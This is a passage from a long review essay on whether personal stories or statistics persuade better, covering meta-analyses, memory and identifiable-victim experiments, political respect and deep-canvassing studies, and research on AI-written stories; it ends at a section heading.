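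The explanation could also account for either stories or statistics being more persuasive in environmental messages. A flood or a heatwave can be a severe threat, which should favour stories. But the environment is not primarily a health issue, and the people most affected may live elsewhere, which should both favour statistics. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to measure each reader's engagement instead of inferring it from the topic.

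Even a clear difference between topics would not show that emotion caused it, because experiments on health may use different participants, better stories or duller statistics than experiments on taxes. To isolate emotion, an experimenter would need to raise it for some readers while keeping the issue and both messages the same.

A rival explanation for much of the same evidence is **psychological distance**, or how remote an issue feels in time, in place or in whom it affects. In *How the persuasiveness of statistical evidence compared to personal testimonials* (2024), Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus argue that people think concretely about close issues and abstractly about distant ones, and that evidence works better when it matches the way they are thinking. One person's experience is more concrete than a percentage, so it would persuade better on close issues. The finding that anecdotes do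 better when people decide on their own behalf fits this account as well as it fits emotional engagement.

The two explanations predict different results for a famine abroad, which is distant but upsetting, and for a parking charge that starts tomorrow, which is close but dull. Both would also need to explain the finding by Choi and colleagues that figures about the local area had a larger effect on attitudes. On the distance account, figures should become less persuasive relative to stories as an issue comes closer. Wieluch and Praxmarer-Carus can reply that a close issue may make any message more persuasive, so a local angle could help figures but help stories even more.

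That reply works because they predict only that statistics will become more persuasive relative to anecdotes as distance grows, not that they will be more persuasive at any particular distance. They report experiments that support this, although the earlier tests they review were mixed. One found no difference in intentions, and another found a shift in the expected direction but not the outright advantages its researchers had predicted. A relative advantage is easier to confirm than an outright one, but knowing it isn't enough for a campaigner to choose which message to use.

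Emotional engagement may well help stories persuade in some situations. But as a single explanation for all the findings, it conflicts with Xu's results on health and makes no clear prediction for environmental topics.

### Small and inconsistent differences

O'Keefe and Hoeken raise a more general objection, which would apply to almost any such condition. They looked at how much the effect of a design choice, such as whether to tell a story, changes when researchers specify the conditions. For each of the 15 choices with enough data, they picked the condition with the largest average effect. This raised the effect by a median of only 0.06, roughly from *r* = 0.11 to *r* = 0.17. Specifying two conditions hardly raised it further.

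The results also remained inconsistent. O'Keefe and Hoeken measured this with a **prediction interval**, the range in which the effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. A confidence interval, by contrast, concerns only the average effect. With enough studies, researchers can know the average very precisely and still be unable to predict the next result.

In the data of Shen and colleagues, which O'Keefe and Hoeken also reanalysed, stories had an average lead of 0.067. The confidence interval ran from 0.028 to 0.105, so stories almost certainly had some lead on average. But the prediction interval, which estimates the range of effects in new comparisons, ran from −0.107 to 0.237. If the true effects roughly follow a bell curve, the other message would do better in about one new comparison in five. The prediction interval for the 1997 data on stories and statistics was even wider,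 from −0.307 to 0.385, with positive values favouring statistics. Statistics had a slight lead on average, but stories would do better in about two new comparisons in five.

Looking at specific conditions did not remove this uncertainty. O'Keefe and Hoeken found six conditions under which stories had a significant average lead over other messages, but in all six, the prediction interval included losses larger than that lead. For example, the average lead for printed messages was 0.055, but a new study could plausibly find stories behind by 0.127.

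This is strong evidence against simple rules such as "use a story if the medium is print". It is weaker evidence against emotional engagement, because O'Keefe and Hoeken finished searching for meta-analyses in November 2019, before Freling and colleagues published theirs. They also acknowledge that researchers have mostly tested conditions that are easy to code from a published paper, and that subtler ones might work better. For example, how frightened a particular reader feels might predict more than whether the topic concerns health, but it is harder to code.

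The amount of evidence in a message had a more dependable effect than the choice between a story and statistics. Its average effect was 0.225, with a prediction interval from 0.040 to 0.395, entirely above zero. Vividness had an average effect of 0.150, but its interval ran from −0.168 to 0.440. On the evidence so far, someone with a weak message would therefore do better to add support for the claim than to change the form of the existing support. This fits the view that people respond to relevant information, although more evidence may also persuade simply by making a case look stronger.

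### What an average near zero means

The table sets out the meta-analyses by what they compared.

| Meta-analysis | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allen and Preiss (1997) | Stories and statistics | 15 investigations. Statistics ahead by *r* = 0.074 or 0.101 in later accounts, and by 0.044 on reanalysis |
| *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence* | Stories and statistics | Statistics ahead on beliefs and attitudes, stories on intentions |
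| Freling and colleagues | Stories and statistics | 61 papers. Stories ahead when emotional engagement is high, statistics when it is low |
| Xu | Stories and statistics | 65 comparisons. No significant difference (*r* = 0.016), but stories ahead for disease prevention |
| Choi and colleagues | Stories and statistics about the environment | Stories raise the sense of risk and intentions. The effect of statistics on attitudes depends on other features |
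| Shen and colleagues | Health stories and other health messages | 34 comparisons. Stories ahead by *r* = 0.063 |
| Oschatz and Marker | Stories and other messages | 14 studies. Stories ahead by *d* = 0.14 at first and 0.16 later |
| Braddock and Dillard | Stories and no relevant message | Effects of *r* = 0.17 to 0.23, depending on the outcome |

Xu's average makes it very unlikely that either stories or statistics generally have a large advantage over the other in experiments like those researchers have run so far. This is evidence against the popular advice that communicators should always choose a story over figures.

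Braddock and Dillard's results suggest that stories persuade people more than no message does, and the pooled comparisons of stories with facts do not show that either is ineffective.

The choice between a story and statistics can still matter in a particular case. Suppose the true differences average exactly zero, with a standard deviation of *r* = 0.12, about midway between the values implied by the two datasets that O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed. In about a third of comparisons, one message would then beat the other by more than *r* = 0.12, or a *d* of about 0.24. That is well above the average lead in any of the direct comparisons, but the story would win only half the time, so a campaigner would have to test the actual messages to find out which was better. O'Keefe and Hoeken add that even a small advantage can decide a close election.

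The averages are also of little use for predicting what happens when people see many stories. Every study that Shen and colleagues pooled showed people a message only once, whereas real campaigns repeat their messages. Shen and colleagues note that repetition could make stories more effective or cause them to backfire.

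## Experiments on when stories win: memory, weak facts and single victims

Researchers have looked for conditions in which stories reliably persuade better than facts by changing one thing at a time, such as the delay before they ask for an opinion or the strength of the facts inside a story. Some experiments produced effects many times larger than the pooled averages. One of the most famous effects disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiment with a larger sample.

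### How fast stories and figures fade

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) told people about three imaginary products, such as a restaurant or a video game, that each had a number of reviews. People estimated the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive. Any share of the reviews could be positive, so the sensible starting guess was 50%.

Each person then saw a statistic about one product, a story about another and nothing about the third. A statistic might be that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. A story gave a single reviewer's verdict and described what had happened in six or seven sentences. In one story, a man called Justin was served stale fish and the waiter was rude. People gave their estimates immediately and again a day later, and accurate answers raised their chance of winning $30. The final sample was 985 people.

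| | Shift from 50% at once | Shift a day later | Share of the effect lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 20.6 points | 5.6 points | 73% |
| Story | 18.3 points | 12.3 points | 32% |

The statistic had a slightly larger effect at first, but by the next day the story's effect was more than twice as large. When asked what they remembered, 61% of people correctly recalled that they had read a story and whether it was good or bad news, compared with 27% for the statistic. People who remembered the information changed their estimates very little from one day to the next, so most of the fading came from people who had forgotten it altogether.

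Graeber and colleagues explain this by competition between memories. A question about the restaurant acts as a cue, and anything in memory that resembles the right item may come to mind in its place. In their model, the probability of recalling the right item is

*r* = 1 / Σ *S*(*e*, *c*),

where *S*(*e*, *c*) is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between a memory *e* and the cued item *c*. The sum covers every memory, including the right one, which has a similarity of 1. Suppose two other memories compete with it. If each has a similarity of 0.8, the probability of recall is 1/2.6, or 38%. If each has a similarity of 0.2, it is 1/1.4, or 71%. One count of reviews looks much like another, whereas stale sushi is hard to confuse with a video game that keeps crashing.

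Further experiments supported this account. When people learned about only one product, so that little else could interfere, the gap between stories and statistics almost vanished. It widened with three products and again with six, mainly because people forgot more of the statistics. Imagining some context also helped people remember numbers. Some people who had seen only numbers, or a single rating without a story, had to imagine what a typical review might say. A day later, 43% of them recalled the information correctly, compared with 33% of those who had not done this.

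Stories can also interfere with each other. In another experiment, everyone read a positive story about the interior of a bar, along with negative stories about a restaurant and a café. When those two stories were also about interiors, 37% of people recalled the bar story correctly, compared with 47% when they were about food and service. Even with the food and service stories, the bar story lost about three-quarters of its effect in a day, as much as the statistics had lost in the main experiment. How long a story's effect lasts therefore depends heavily on what else people have read. The competing stories were negative and about other places, so this doesn't show that many similar stories supporting one claim would weaken each other.

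In the draft, a story that fitted its cue was only slightly easier to recall than one that had little to do with it (47% against 40%, a difference that could be chance). But the published version, *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), reports that people recall a story better when its content is closer to the cue. If so, a reader should recall the story of Daniel's accident more readily in a conversation about children and traffic than in one about council budgets.

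If stories generally fade more slowly than other messages, their lead should grow over time, but Oschatz and Marker's pooled lead hardly changed. This may be partly because the messages in their studies had more context than a bare count of reviews. People may also connect a message about smoking or road safety with things they already know, which they couldn't do with an imaginary restaurant. Stories' memory advantage is best established over isolated numbers that people see among other numbers.

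### Stories that turn out to be irrelevant

In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) tested whether people can disregard a story after learning that it was false or about something else. They showed 1,500 people an analyst's verdict on each of several imaginary companies. Some verdicts were simply that the company was good or bad, while others came with a paragraph of praise or criticism. Participants then learned whether each verdict was really about that company or an unrelated one.

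If the information concerned an unrelated company, people's estimates should have returned to the starting point of 50%. They stayed 1.3 points away after a bare verdict and 4.2 points away after a verdict with a paragraph. This gap of about three points recurred in four more preregistered experiments, whose plans the researchers had published before collecting data. In one of them, people knew the information was irrelevant before they read it.

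Forgetting can't explain this result, because people answered within minutes. Musolff and colleagues argue that a vivid description makes people imagine a good or bad company, and that they can't fully undo the impression. The evidence that neutral wording removes the effect is weak. The gap was 2.4 points among people who read the original paragraphs as text. With more neutral paragraphs, it was 0.9 points and no longer statistically significant, but a rough calculation gives *p* = 0.14 for the difference between the two gaps.

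The paragraphs were also barely stories. The published example praises a company's executives for their vision and discipline but describes no event. The results may reflect the effect of warm or harsh language more than the effect of narrative. The experiment compared the paragraph only with a single opinion, so it can't show whether people would find a retracted study of 40 towns equally hard to ignore.

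### Strong and weak facts inside a story

Campaigners can combine stories and facts by putting the facts inside a story. Krause and Rucker tested this in the three experiments of *Strategic Storytelling* and found that a story made weak facts more persuasive and strong facts less so. In one experiment, they asked people for an email address after the message. Of those who had read strong facts on their own, 34% agreed, compared with 18% of those who had read the same facts in a story.

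Their explanation is that a story reduces counterarguing. On this account, it helps most when the facts are weak, because a reader who stops to think about them will mostly come up with objections. If the facts are strong, thinking will mostly give the reader reasons to agree, and a story can distract from those. For example, a reader worried about Daniel could pass over a 22% fall in injuries across 40 towns, which might have impressed them if they had thought about it.

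This reversal is better evidence that stories reduce thinking than if stories had always helped. If stories persuaded only because they are vivid or pleasant, they should help strong facts as well as weak ones. But the experiments don't show how strong a fact must be before a story starts to hurt it, which a campaigner would need to know.

The arrangement of the facts may also matter. In *Fact versus Fiction*, Krause-Galoni and Rucker compared advertisements that scattered product claims through a story with others that grouped the claims. Grouping led people to think more about the claims without making the story less absorbing, and it increased persuasion when the claims were strong. A speaker with strong facts could therefore pause the story and present them together.

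Irrelevant details can also weaken good evidence. In *Fooling Yourself*, Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge which of two possibilities was true, using clues whose reliability they knew. Some clues were accurate but favoured neither possibility, so they should have left beliefs unchanged. But after such a clue, some people answered as if the two possibilities were equally likely, even when earlier clues had favoured one.

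People made this mistake most often when the clues were part of a story, less often in an abstract problem about urns, and almost never when the story included an explicit statement that there was no new information. In simulations, the mistake made beliefs less accurate and delayed decisions. A speaker could therefore use true but irrelevant details to create doubt.

### A story and statistics together

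Placing a story next to statistics seems to work better than putting statistics inside a story. In *Testing the Persuasiveness of Evidence*, Allen and colleagues found that messages with both kinds of evidence were more persuasive than messages with either alone. They used 15 different messages, so one unusually good story is unlikely to explain the result. Jaramillo, Horne and Goldwater cite this finding in *The impact of anecdotal information on medical decision-making*, along with a 2005 paper by Hornikx.

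However, the combined messages contained two pieces of support for the claim, while the other messages contained one or none. O'Keefe and Hoeken's review found that more evidence usually makes a message more persuasive. To show that the mixture itself helps, researchers would have to compare a story plus a statistic with two equally good statistics, which Allen and colleagues did not do.

The result also applies only when the story and the statistics support the same conclusion. When they conflict, the story can lead people to discount the statistics, as in the experiments on medical decisions described earlier. In one experiment on charitable giving, people gave less when statistics accompanied a story, even though both described children or families in need.

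### One victim or many

The **identifiable victim effect** is the tendency to give more help to one specific person than to many people described by statistics. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) ran some of the best-known experiments on it in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 to fill in a survey about technology, then gave them a letter asking them to donate to the charity Save the Children.

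One version of the letter had a photograph and a short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced hunger. Another gave statistics, including that food shortages in Malawi affected more than three million children. In the first experiment, with 121 people, those who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, and those who read the statistics gave $1.17. The reported spread of donations implies an effect size (*d*) of nearly 0.9, many times the average difference between stories and statistics in the meta-analyses.

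Half of the people first read a short lesson explaining that specific victims attract more sympathy than statistics do. In this group, gifts for Rokia fell to $1.36, while gifts after the figures hardly changed, at $1.26. In a later experiment, 159 people read Rokia's letter, the figures or both. They gave $2.38 after the letter alone, $1.14 after the figures alone and $1.43 after both. Small and colleagues concluded that careful thought reduces sympathy for a single victim without creating sympathy for large numbers of victims.

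The letters differed in more than the number of victims, though. Only Rokia's letter had a photograph, and only hers promised that any donation would go to a named child. Donors may have liked knowing where the money would go, or felt that $5 could change one girl's life but do little for eleven million hungry people in Ethiopia. There was little direct evidence that sympathy explained the larger donations to Rokia. In the first experiment, people who read about her did not report significantly stronger feelings than those who read the figures, although their feelings were more closely linked to how much they gave.

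Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the work in a preregistered study and found no effect. The type of victim explained 0.0% of the variation in donations (95% confidence interval 0.0% to 0.3%), and the top of that range corresponds to a *d* of about 0.11. Participants said how much they would give rather than giving real money, so an effect on actual donations could still exist. But this difference in method would have to matter a great deal to reduce a *d* of 0.9 to almost zero.

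A small general effect could still exist. *The identifiable victim effect*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies, found an average effect of *r* = 0.05, or *d* = 0.10, which is just inside the range that Maier and colleagues did not rule out. The effect was most reliable for a single victim, particularly a photographed child in poverty who bore little responsibility for the situation. Rokia fits that description closely, so an unsuitable victim can't explain the failed replication.

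Another well-known experiment on single victims, by Kogut and Ritov, also failed to replicate. In *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated it with 2,003 people in the United States and found no evidence that a single identified victim attracts more help.

Some recent experiments do find the effect. In *Giving farm animals a name and a face* (2024), meat-eaters gave more money to save a runaway calf from slaughter when the appeal identified a single animal. Identifying several calves did not increase donations. The study is a useful counterexample because the donations were real, but it tested appeals for calves, so it can't support a general claim about human victims. A charity can reasonably expect one child's story to raise a little more than figures would, or no more, but it shouldn't expect donations to double.

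The failed replication also weakens the claim that adding statistics to a story reduces its appeal, because if Rokia's story raises no more money than statistics alone, it has no advantage to lose.

### Protecting figures from anecdotes

Someone who looks up a vaccine online may find the official rate of side effects next to posts by people who say they suffered them. In *The Influence of Narrative v. Statistical Information on Perceiving Vaccination Risks*, Betsch, Ulshöfer and colleagues (2011) studied how people judge risk when they see both. Highly emotional accounts of harm made vaccination seem riskier than less emotional ones did.

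In later experiments, even a bare statement that harm had occurred raised the perceived risk, so removing the emotion from a post is not enough to keep readers' estimates in line with the official figures. Readers may be treating each post as one more case to add to the official count, which should already include it.

Changing how the figures are displayed has been more successful. In *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005) asked people to imagine that they had angina, chest pain caused by poor blood flow to the heart, and to choose between bypass surgery and balloon angioplasty, which is less invasive but has a lower cure rate. Everyone read stories from invented patients. Some saw the cure rates in a sentence and others in a **pictograph**, which shows a percentage as a grid of icons.

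In the second of two studies, 40% of people who saw the pictograph chose bypass surgery, compared with 27% of those who didn't. A quiz that made people weigh up the treatments had no such effect (27% against 28%). These numbers alone don't prove that the pictograph reduced the stories' influence, because it might have just made bypass surgery look better.

Slides on the National Academies website help rule that out. When the patients' stories reinforced the statistics, about 40% of people chose bypass surgery, whether they saw plain statistics or a pictograph. When the stories were split evenly between the two treatments, 20% chose surgery after plain statistics and 44% after a pictograph. The pictograph therefore made a difference only when the stories gave a misleading impression of the odds.

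The important result is that the mix of stories stopped changing people's choices. Neither percentage is the correct one, since a patient might sensibly accept a lower chance of a cure to avoid major surgery. All of these choices were hypothetical, and a frightened patient might take less notice of a pictograph. Pictographs also need reliable statistics, which many political arguments lack.

### Which findings have held up

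Separate experiments have found that pictographs help, including the earlier research on medical anecdotes, which found a similar benefit. More than one experiment has also found that reports of harm raise the perceived risk of a vaccine. The evidence for an advantage in combining a story with statistics comes from Allen and colleagues' 15 messages and the other paper that Jaramillo and colleagues cite, but nobody has shown that the combination itself, rather than the extra evidence, produces the advantage.

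Several large experiments have found the memory advantage and the lingering effect of irrelevant stories, but Roth and Zimmermann worked on all of them, and most used imaginary products and companies. The finding that stories help weak facts and hurt strong ones comes from one paper with three experiments, and its follow-up shares an author. The effect of irrelevant clues comes from a single study. The single-victim effect has had the most thorough independent testing, which did not reproduce the large effect originally reported.

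## Personal stories in political disagreement between people

Many experiments on stories use products, treatments or charities that people have no firm views about. But in a political argument, the listener usually already disagrees with the speaker. The best-known research on personal stories in politics tested only whether they improve the listener's opinion of the speaker, not whether they change the listener's mind.

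### Respect for an opponent

In *Personal experiences bridge moral and political divides better than facts*, Kubin, Puryear and colleagues (2021) report 15 studies of how Americans judge people who disagree with them. They first asked 251 people what would make them respect an opposing opinion on a moral issue such as abortion. Facts and statistics came up in 56% of the answers, and personal experience in 21%. A representative sample of 859 people also expected to have more respect for an opponent who relied on facts.

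In the fourth study, 177 people gave their views on taxes, coal and guns, then read about someone who disagreed with them. Some of these opponents had formed their view through experience, such as losing a job because of new coal regulations, and others through facts they had read. Participants respected those who drew on experience more (*d* = 0.38) and thought them more rational (*d* = 0.51).

Later studies tested simpler explanations. One was that facts might seem vague next to a story, so the researchers used facts that a pilot group had rated as more specific and concrete than the experiences, and got the same pattern. In another study, 1,897 people read about a Black woman on the other side of the gun debate, who gave an experience, facts or no reason. Compared with giving no reason, facts raised respect for her by a *d* of about 0.27, roughly half the increase of about 0.56 from an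 experience.

The most realistic of the reading studies used real statistics from campaign groups on both sides of the gun debate and real experiences from other people. Among its 1,565 participants, experiences again earned more respect than statistics, with a *d* of about 0.30. This means a random reader of an experience would show more respect than a random reader of a statistic about 58% of the time.

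The researchers also studied live conversations about guns between 153 people in public places in North Carolina and research assistants posing as passers-by. The assistants took the opposite side from each participant and used memorised prompts containing either experiences or facts. Coders who didn't know which version an assistant had used rated participants' replies as more respectful when the assistant had shared experiences. The assistants themselves knew, though, and may have told the stories more warmly than they recited the facts.

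The evidence from YouTube and television is weaker. Across 300,978 comments on 194 videos about abortion, the tone was more positive on videos that told personal stories than on factual ones. But viewers chose their own videos, and people who choose to watch a woman describe her abortion may already sympathise with her. The researchers also coded 137 transcripts in which CNN hosts interviewed conservatives or Fox News hosts interviewed liberals. Hosts treated guests who relied more on experience as somewhat more rational (*r* = 0.20), but the overall link between relying on experience and being treated with respect was not significant.

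Kubin and colleagues preregistered all but one of the studies. The direction of the effect is consistent, but its size is less clear. They report a pooled effect on respect of *g* = 1.86 (*g* is nearly the same as *d*), yet in the individual experiments reported in enough detail to calculate an effect, it ranges from about 0.3 to just under 1. A second estimate from the same pooled analysis, 0.58, is much more plausible.

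### The part played by harm

Personal experiences earned the most respect when they involved harm. In one study of 255 people, some read about an opponent who had used a gun to protect their family from an intruder, some about an opponent who had taken a firearm safety course, and some about one who cited facts. Average respect for these opponents was 5.34, 4.55 and 3.95, respectively. Harm accounted for more than half of the 1.39-point gap between the intruder story and the facts, although the safety course story also earned more respect than the facts.

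The harm had to be relevant to the issue. An opponent who based their views about guns on their business going bankrupt earned no more respect than one who cited facts. Respect was also higher when the harm was closer to the speaker, averaging 5.08 for opponents who had suffered it themselves, 4.66 for those with a friend or relative who had, and 4.21 for those who had only read about someone who had.

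Kubin and colleagues explain this through perceived rationality. Everyone can see why a person would want to avoid harm, so an opponent who has been harmed seems rational, and people respect opponents who seem rational. The researchers tested this with a **mediation analysis**, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some other variable. In the fourth study, experience raised ratings of rationality by 0.65 points, and the reported result implies that each of those points went with about 0.74 points of respect:

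indirect effect = 0.65 × 0.74 ≈ 0.48.

The total effect on respect was 0.44 points, so ratings of rationality could account for all of it.

This does not prove that seeing an opponent as rational caused the respect. As with absorption in a story, the researchers randomised the message but not the reaction to it, and someone who warms to an opponent may rate them highly on both questions. The last study also fits the explanation poorly. Its 1,412 participants judged an opponent on immigration who was either a layperson with a relevant experience, a layperson with facts or a scientist with research findings. They rated the scientist at least as rational as the layperson with the experience (4.20 against 4.02, not a significant difference) but respected the scientist less (4.46 against 4.64).

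People may also respect personal experiences more than facts because experiences are harder to doubt. They can answer one statistic with another, but it is hard to tell someone that an event in their own life didn't happen. In a study of 508 people, participants were most doubtful when an opponent cited facts on a moral issue. Facts earned as much respect as experiences when the two sides agreed, or when the topic wasn't a moral one, such as blenders. In the immigration study, participants also doubted the layperson's experience less than the scientist's research, even though the experience was harder to check.

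### Respect without agreement

The researchers asked participants whether they would "be considerate of this person's point of view" and whether the opponent was "logical for holding their stance". Participants could say yes to both without agreeing, so these results don't show that anyone changed their mind about guns, abortion or immigration. Daniel's accident might even make his parent's view easier to set aside. A driver might think that any parent would want a lower speed limit after that, so this parent's view is no sign that the town needs one.

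Kubin and colleagues deliberately left persuasion out of their studies, so the studies are not evidence that stories change political opinions. Axios' *Personal stories have power in political arguments — and pitfalls* (2021) makes the same point, and quotes Kurt Gray, one of the researchers, as saying that experiences shouldn't be the basis of policy.

People can also come to trust an opponent more without agreeing with them. *Personal Narratives Build Trust in Ideological Conflict*, by Hagmann, Minson and Tinsley, reports five experiments with 3,423 people. Participants trusted opponents more when the opponents told a story about themselves than when they gave data or told a story about somebody else. An earlier version, *Personal Narratives Build Trust Across Ideological Divides* (2021), also reports that people preferred to work with storytellers on tasks that required trust, but with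 people who used data on tasks that required thinking.

That preference is compatible with the finding that storytellers look more rational. Someone's experience can be a logical reason for holding a particular view, but this is little evidence of how well they solve problems. The preference also fits the study by Clark and colleagues, in which a story made Dave seem slightly warmer and less competent.

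### Adding facts to experiences

Axios also quotes a commentary on the 15 studies by Annie Duke, who studies decisions, the psychologist Jay Van Bavel and colleagues. They warn that facts can "neutralize the impact of story". They cite a charity experiment in which adding statistics to a child's story made people less likely to donate. This is weak evidence about political respect, because donating is a different response and large replications have failed to find the advantage for single victims that the argument relies on.

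Later results suggest the opposite. Hagmann and colleagues found that speakers who added data to their own story lost no trust. In *Reducing Political Dehumanization by Pairing Facts With Personal Experiences*, Kubin, Gray and von Sikorski (2023) report four studies in the United States and Germany on gun and climate policy. Journalists and social media users could share facts and still increase tolerance of political opponents, as long as they included the opponents' experiences. In Germany, this increased tolerance only among people with more extreme views. Like the original studies, these measured how people saw their opponents, not whether they came to agree with them.

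The commentary's other warning, that a false personal story could earn more respect than the facts that would correct it, is harder to dismiss. The original studies support it fairly directly, because the researchers had made up many of the opponents and the assistant in the street conversations recited memorised lines. Participants were therefore often respecting people for experiences nobody had had. The studies did not test whether participants would keep that respect after learning that a story was false.

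### Canvassers who exchange stories with voters

The best evidence on opinions comes from deep canvassing, in which campaigners hold long conversations with voters, listen without judging and exchange personal stories. In *Durably reducing transphobia*, 56 canvassers in South Florida talked with 501 voters for about ten minutes each. They told stories about transgender people and asked voters about times they had been judged for being different. Prejudice was lower for at least three months. But the canvassers also did other things, such as explaining who transgender people are, so the study couldn't show that the stories caused the change.

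Kalla and Broockman (2020), in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation*, tested the stories more directly in three field experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. They recruited voters by post for a series of online surveys that did not mention canvassing. They then randomly assigned each household to a type of conversation, sent canvassers to the door and kept surveying the voters for weeks or months. Participants showed no sign of connecting the surveys with the visits, so they were less likely to have answered to please the canvasser.

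The first experiment concerned unauthorised immigrants and took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 elections. In the full version, canvassers asked for the voter's opinion, told a story about an immigrant they knew (or about themselves, if they were immigrants), and asked the voter about a time when someone had shown them compassion. Then they corrected common misconceptions and argued for their side. The abbreviated version left out the exchange of stories. A third group had a one-minute conversation about something else.

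The table shows effects (*d*) relative to the unrelated conversation, averaged over all the follow-up surveys.

| Topic | Conversation | Average length | Policy views | Prejudice reduced by | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrants | Stories and arguments | 11 minutes | 0.09 | 0.07 | 3–6 months |
| Immigrants | Arguments only | 5 minutes | Not detectable | Not detectable | 3–6 months |
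| Transgender people | Own stories and a video | 10.5 minutes | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1 month |
| Transgender people | Video story only | 7.7 minutes | 0.07 | 0.09 | 1 month |
| Transgender people | Own stories by phone | 6.6 minutes | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1 month |

These effects are small. At *d* = 0.08, a random voter from the story group would be more favourable than a random voter from the comparison group about 52% of the time. The averages include people who came to the door and then refused to talk. About 70% of voters in the full version finished the conversation, so if unfinished conversations had no effect, the effect on those who finished was roughly 0.08 / 0.70, or 0.11.

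The effects were durable, however. In the immigration experiment, the effect on policy views was 0.11 after a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after three to six months, even though President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants for part of that time. In the other two experiments, the effects were about the same after voters had watched an opposing advertisement.

Persuading voters this way takes a lot of time. The organisations in the immigration experiment spent about two months preparing. The full conversation then raised the share of pro-immigrant policies that voters strongly supported from 29% to 33%, and the share they supported at all by 2.2 percentage points (*p* = 0.058). If the 2.2-point estimate is right, canvassers gained one extra supporter of a typical policy for about every 45 voters who came to the door. Talking to that many voters took more than eight hours,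 not counting the walking or the unanswered doors.

### Which part of the conversation mattered

In the immigration experiment, the full conversation moved policy views by 0.06 more than the abbreviated one, so the part that the canvassers left out mattered. Kalla and Broockman's claim in their abstract that arguments alone had no effect is less certain. The results imply an effect of about 0.03 for the abbreviated version, which the experiment was too small to distinguish from zero.

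The full version was also twice as long. Kalla and Broockman reply that the longer conversation did no better in their second experiment, and that filling the time with something else would have created a new difference between the groups. More seriously, the full version combined stories with non-judgmental listening, and either could have produced the effect.

*Listen for a change?* tested the effects of storytelling and listening separately. Trained canvassers had video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 people about unauthorised immigration. The researchers randomly decided whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and, independently, whether the canvasser listened without judgment. The story reduced prejudice and changed views on policy, and both effects lasted for five weeks. Non-judgmental listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser but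 made no difference to persuasion, with or without the story.

That result casts doubt on the idea that winning someone's respect helps win their agreement. People thought better of a canvasser who listened well but were no more likely to adopt the canvasser's view. Respect might still lead to agreement over a longer relationship, which can't be observed in a single conversation.

Neither experiment compared a story with an equally long set of facts. In the immigration canvass, the most persuasive conversation contained both. The results therefore support adding a story to a political conversation, but provide less evidence about replacing facts with one.

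Kalla and Broockman's second experiment tested whether canvassers and voters needed to share their own stories. In one version, canvassers only showed and discussed a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager tried to make her use the men's toilets. In the other, they also told their own stories and asked voters for theirs. The two versions had similar effects, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful difference. The versions also overlapped, because canvassers told a story of their own in 19% of the conversations meant to use only the video, compared with 85% of the others.

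Kalla later told The Assembly, a North Carolina news outlet, that more recent research suggested the canvasser's own story matters most. This is compatible with the video result if a canvasser's story usually helps more than a voter's but a good story from someone else can replace the canvasser's. Stories don't work on every issue, though. Kalla and Broockman mention an earlier canvass on abortion in which stories failed to persuade.

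### What a real speaker adds

Unlike someone reading a written anecdote, a voter talking to a canvasser at the door can ask what happened next, or why, and notice if the answers don't fit together. A local canvasser also risks being caught in a lie. Kalla and Broockman argue in *Voter Outreach Campaigns Can Reduce Affective Polarization among Implementing Political Activists* that these conversations can also make canvassers less hostile to the other side. A language model can follow a deep-canvassing script, as researchers have since instructed some models to do, but any experience it claims as its own is invented.

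These studies don't clearly show how much a real speaker contributes to persuasion. The video of the transgender woman worked without her being there, but a canvasser still showed it at the door and discussed it. Phone conversations had smaller effects than visits, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to calls or visits. They phoned people canvassers hadn't reached in person.

Firsthand experience seems to matter more for respect than for persuasion. Kubin and colleagues found more respect for opponents who had suffered themselves, and Hagmann and colleagues found more trust in people who told their own story. But in the immigration experiment, canvassers who weren't immigrants changed policy views about as much as those who were (0.08 against 0.12). A writer can claim firsthand experience as easily as secondhand knowledge, and the readers who respected invented opponents had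 only read descriptions of them.

To measure what truth and presence add, researchers would have to keep the story the same and change how voters receive it. Some voters could hear it from the person it happened to, some could hear it from an actor, and some could read it. A difference between the actor and the written version would show what presence adds. A difference between the real speaker and the actor would show what truth adds. Since both would say the same words, that difference could come only from their manner or their answers to voters' questions, so the experiment would have to let voters ask questions.

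## Whether stories written by AI absorb and persuade readers

Some of the stories people read online may now be written by language models. Researchers can separate the effect of the text itself from the effect of knowing that a machine wrote it by varying a story's actual author and its stated author independently.

Chu and Liu (2024) ran three preregistered experiments in *Can AI tell good stories?*. They had ChatGPT, using GPT-4, write its own versions of stories that people had written for earlier research, from the same descriptions and materials. Each story was labeled as written by a human or by AI, and some labels were false. They measured absorption, counterarguing and story-consistent beliefs, meaning agreement with what the story implies.

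| Outcome | AI-written text compared with human-written text | AI label compared with human label |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Lower in one experiment, similar in two | Lower |
| Counterarguing | Lower in two experiments, similar in one | Higher |
| Story-consistent beliefs | Often similar | Lower |

The AI-written versions never absorbed readers more than the human ones, yet in two experiments they drew fewer objections. This fits poorly with the theory that stories persuade because absorbed readers stop arguing. Chu and Liu suggest that the model's fluent, logical writing made its stories believable, which is closer to the idea that people scrutinise a text less when it is easy to follow. Fewer objections did not generally lead to more agreement, either.

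Whether a story was labeled as AI-written had a more consistent effect than whether AI actually wrote it. Chu said in the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) that AI is "still weaker at writing engaging stories than people are", but readers found the AI's text less absorbing in only one of the three experiments. All of these comparisons were between stories, so they can't show whether either version would have persuaded more people than a list of facts.

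### Differences in the texts

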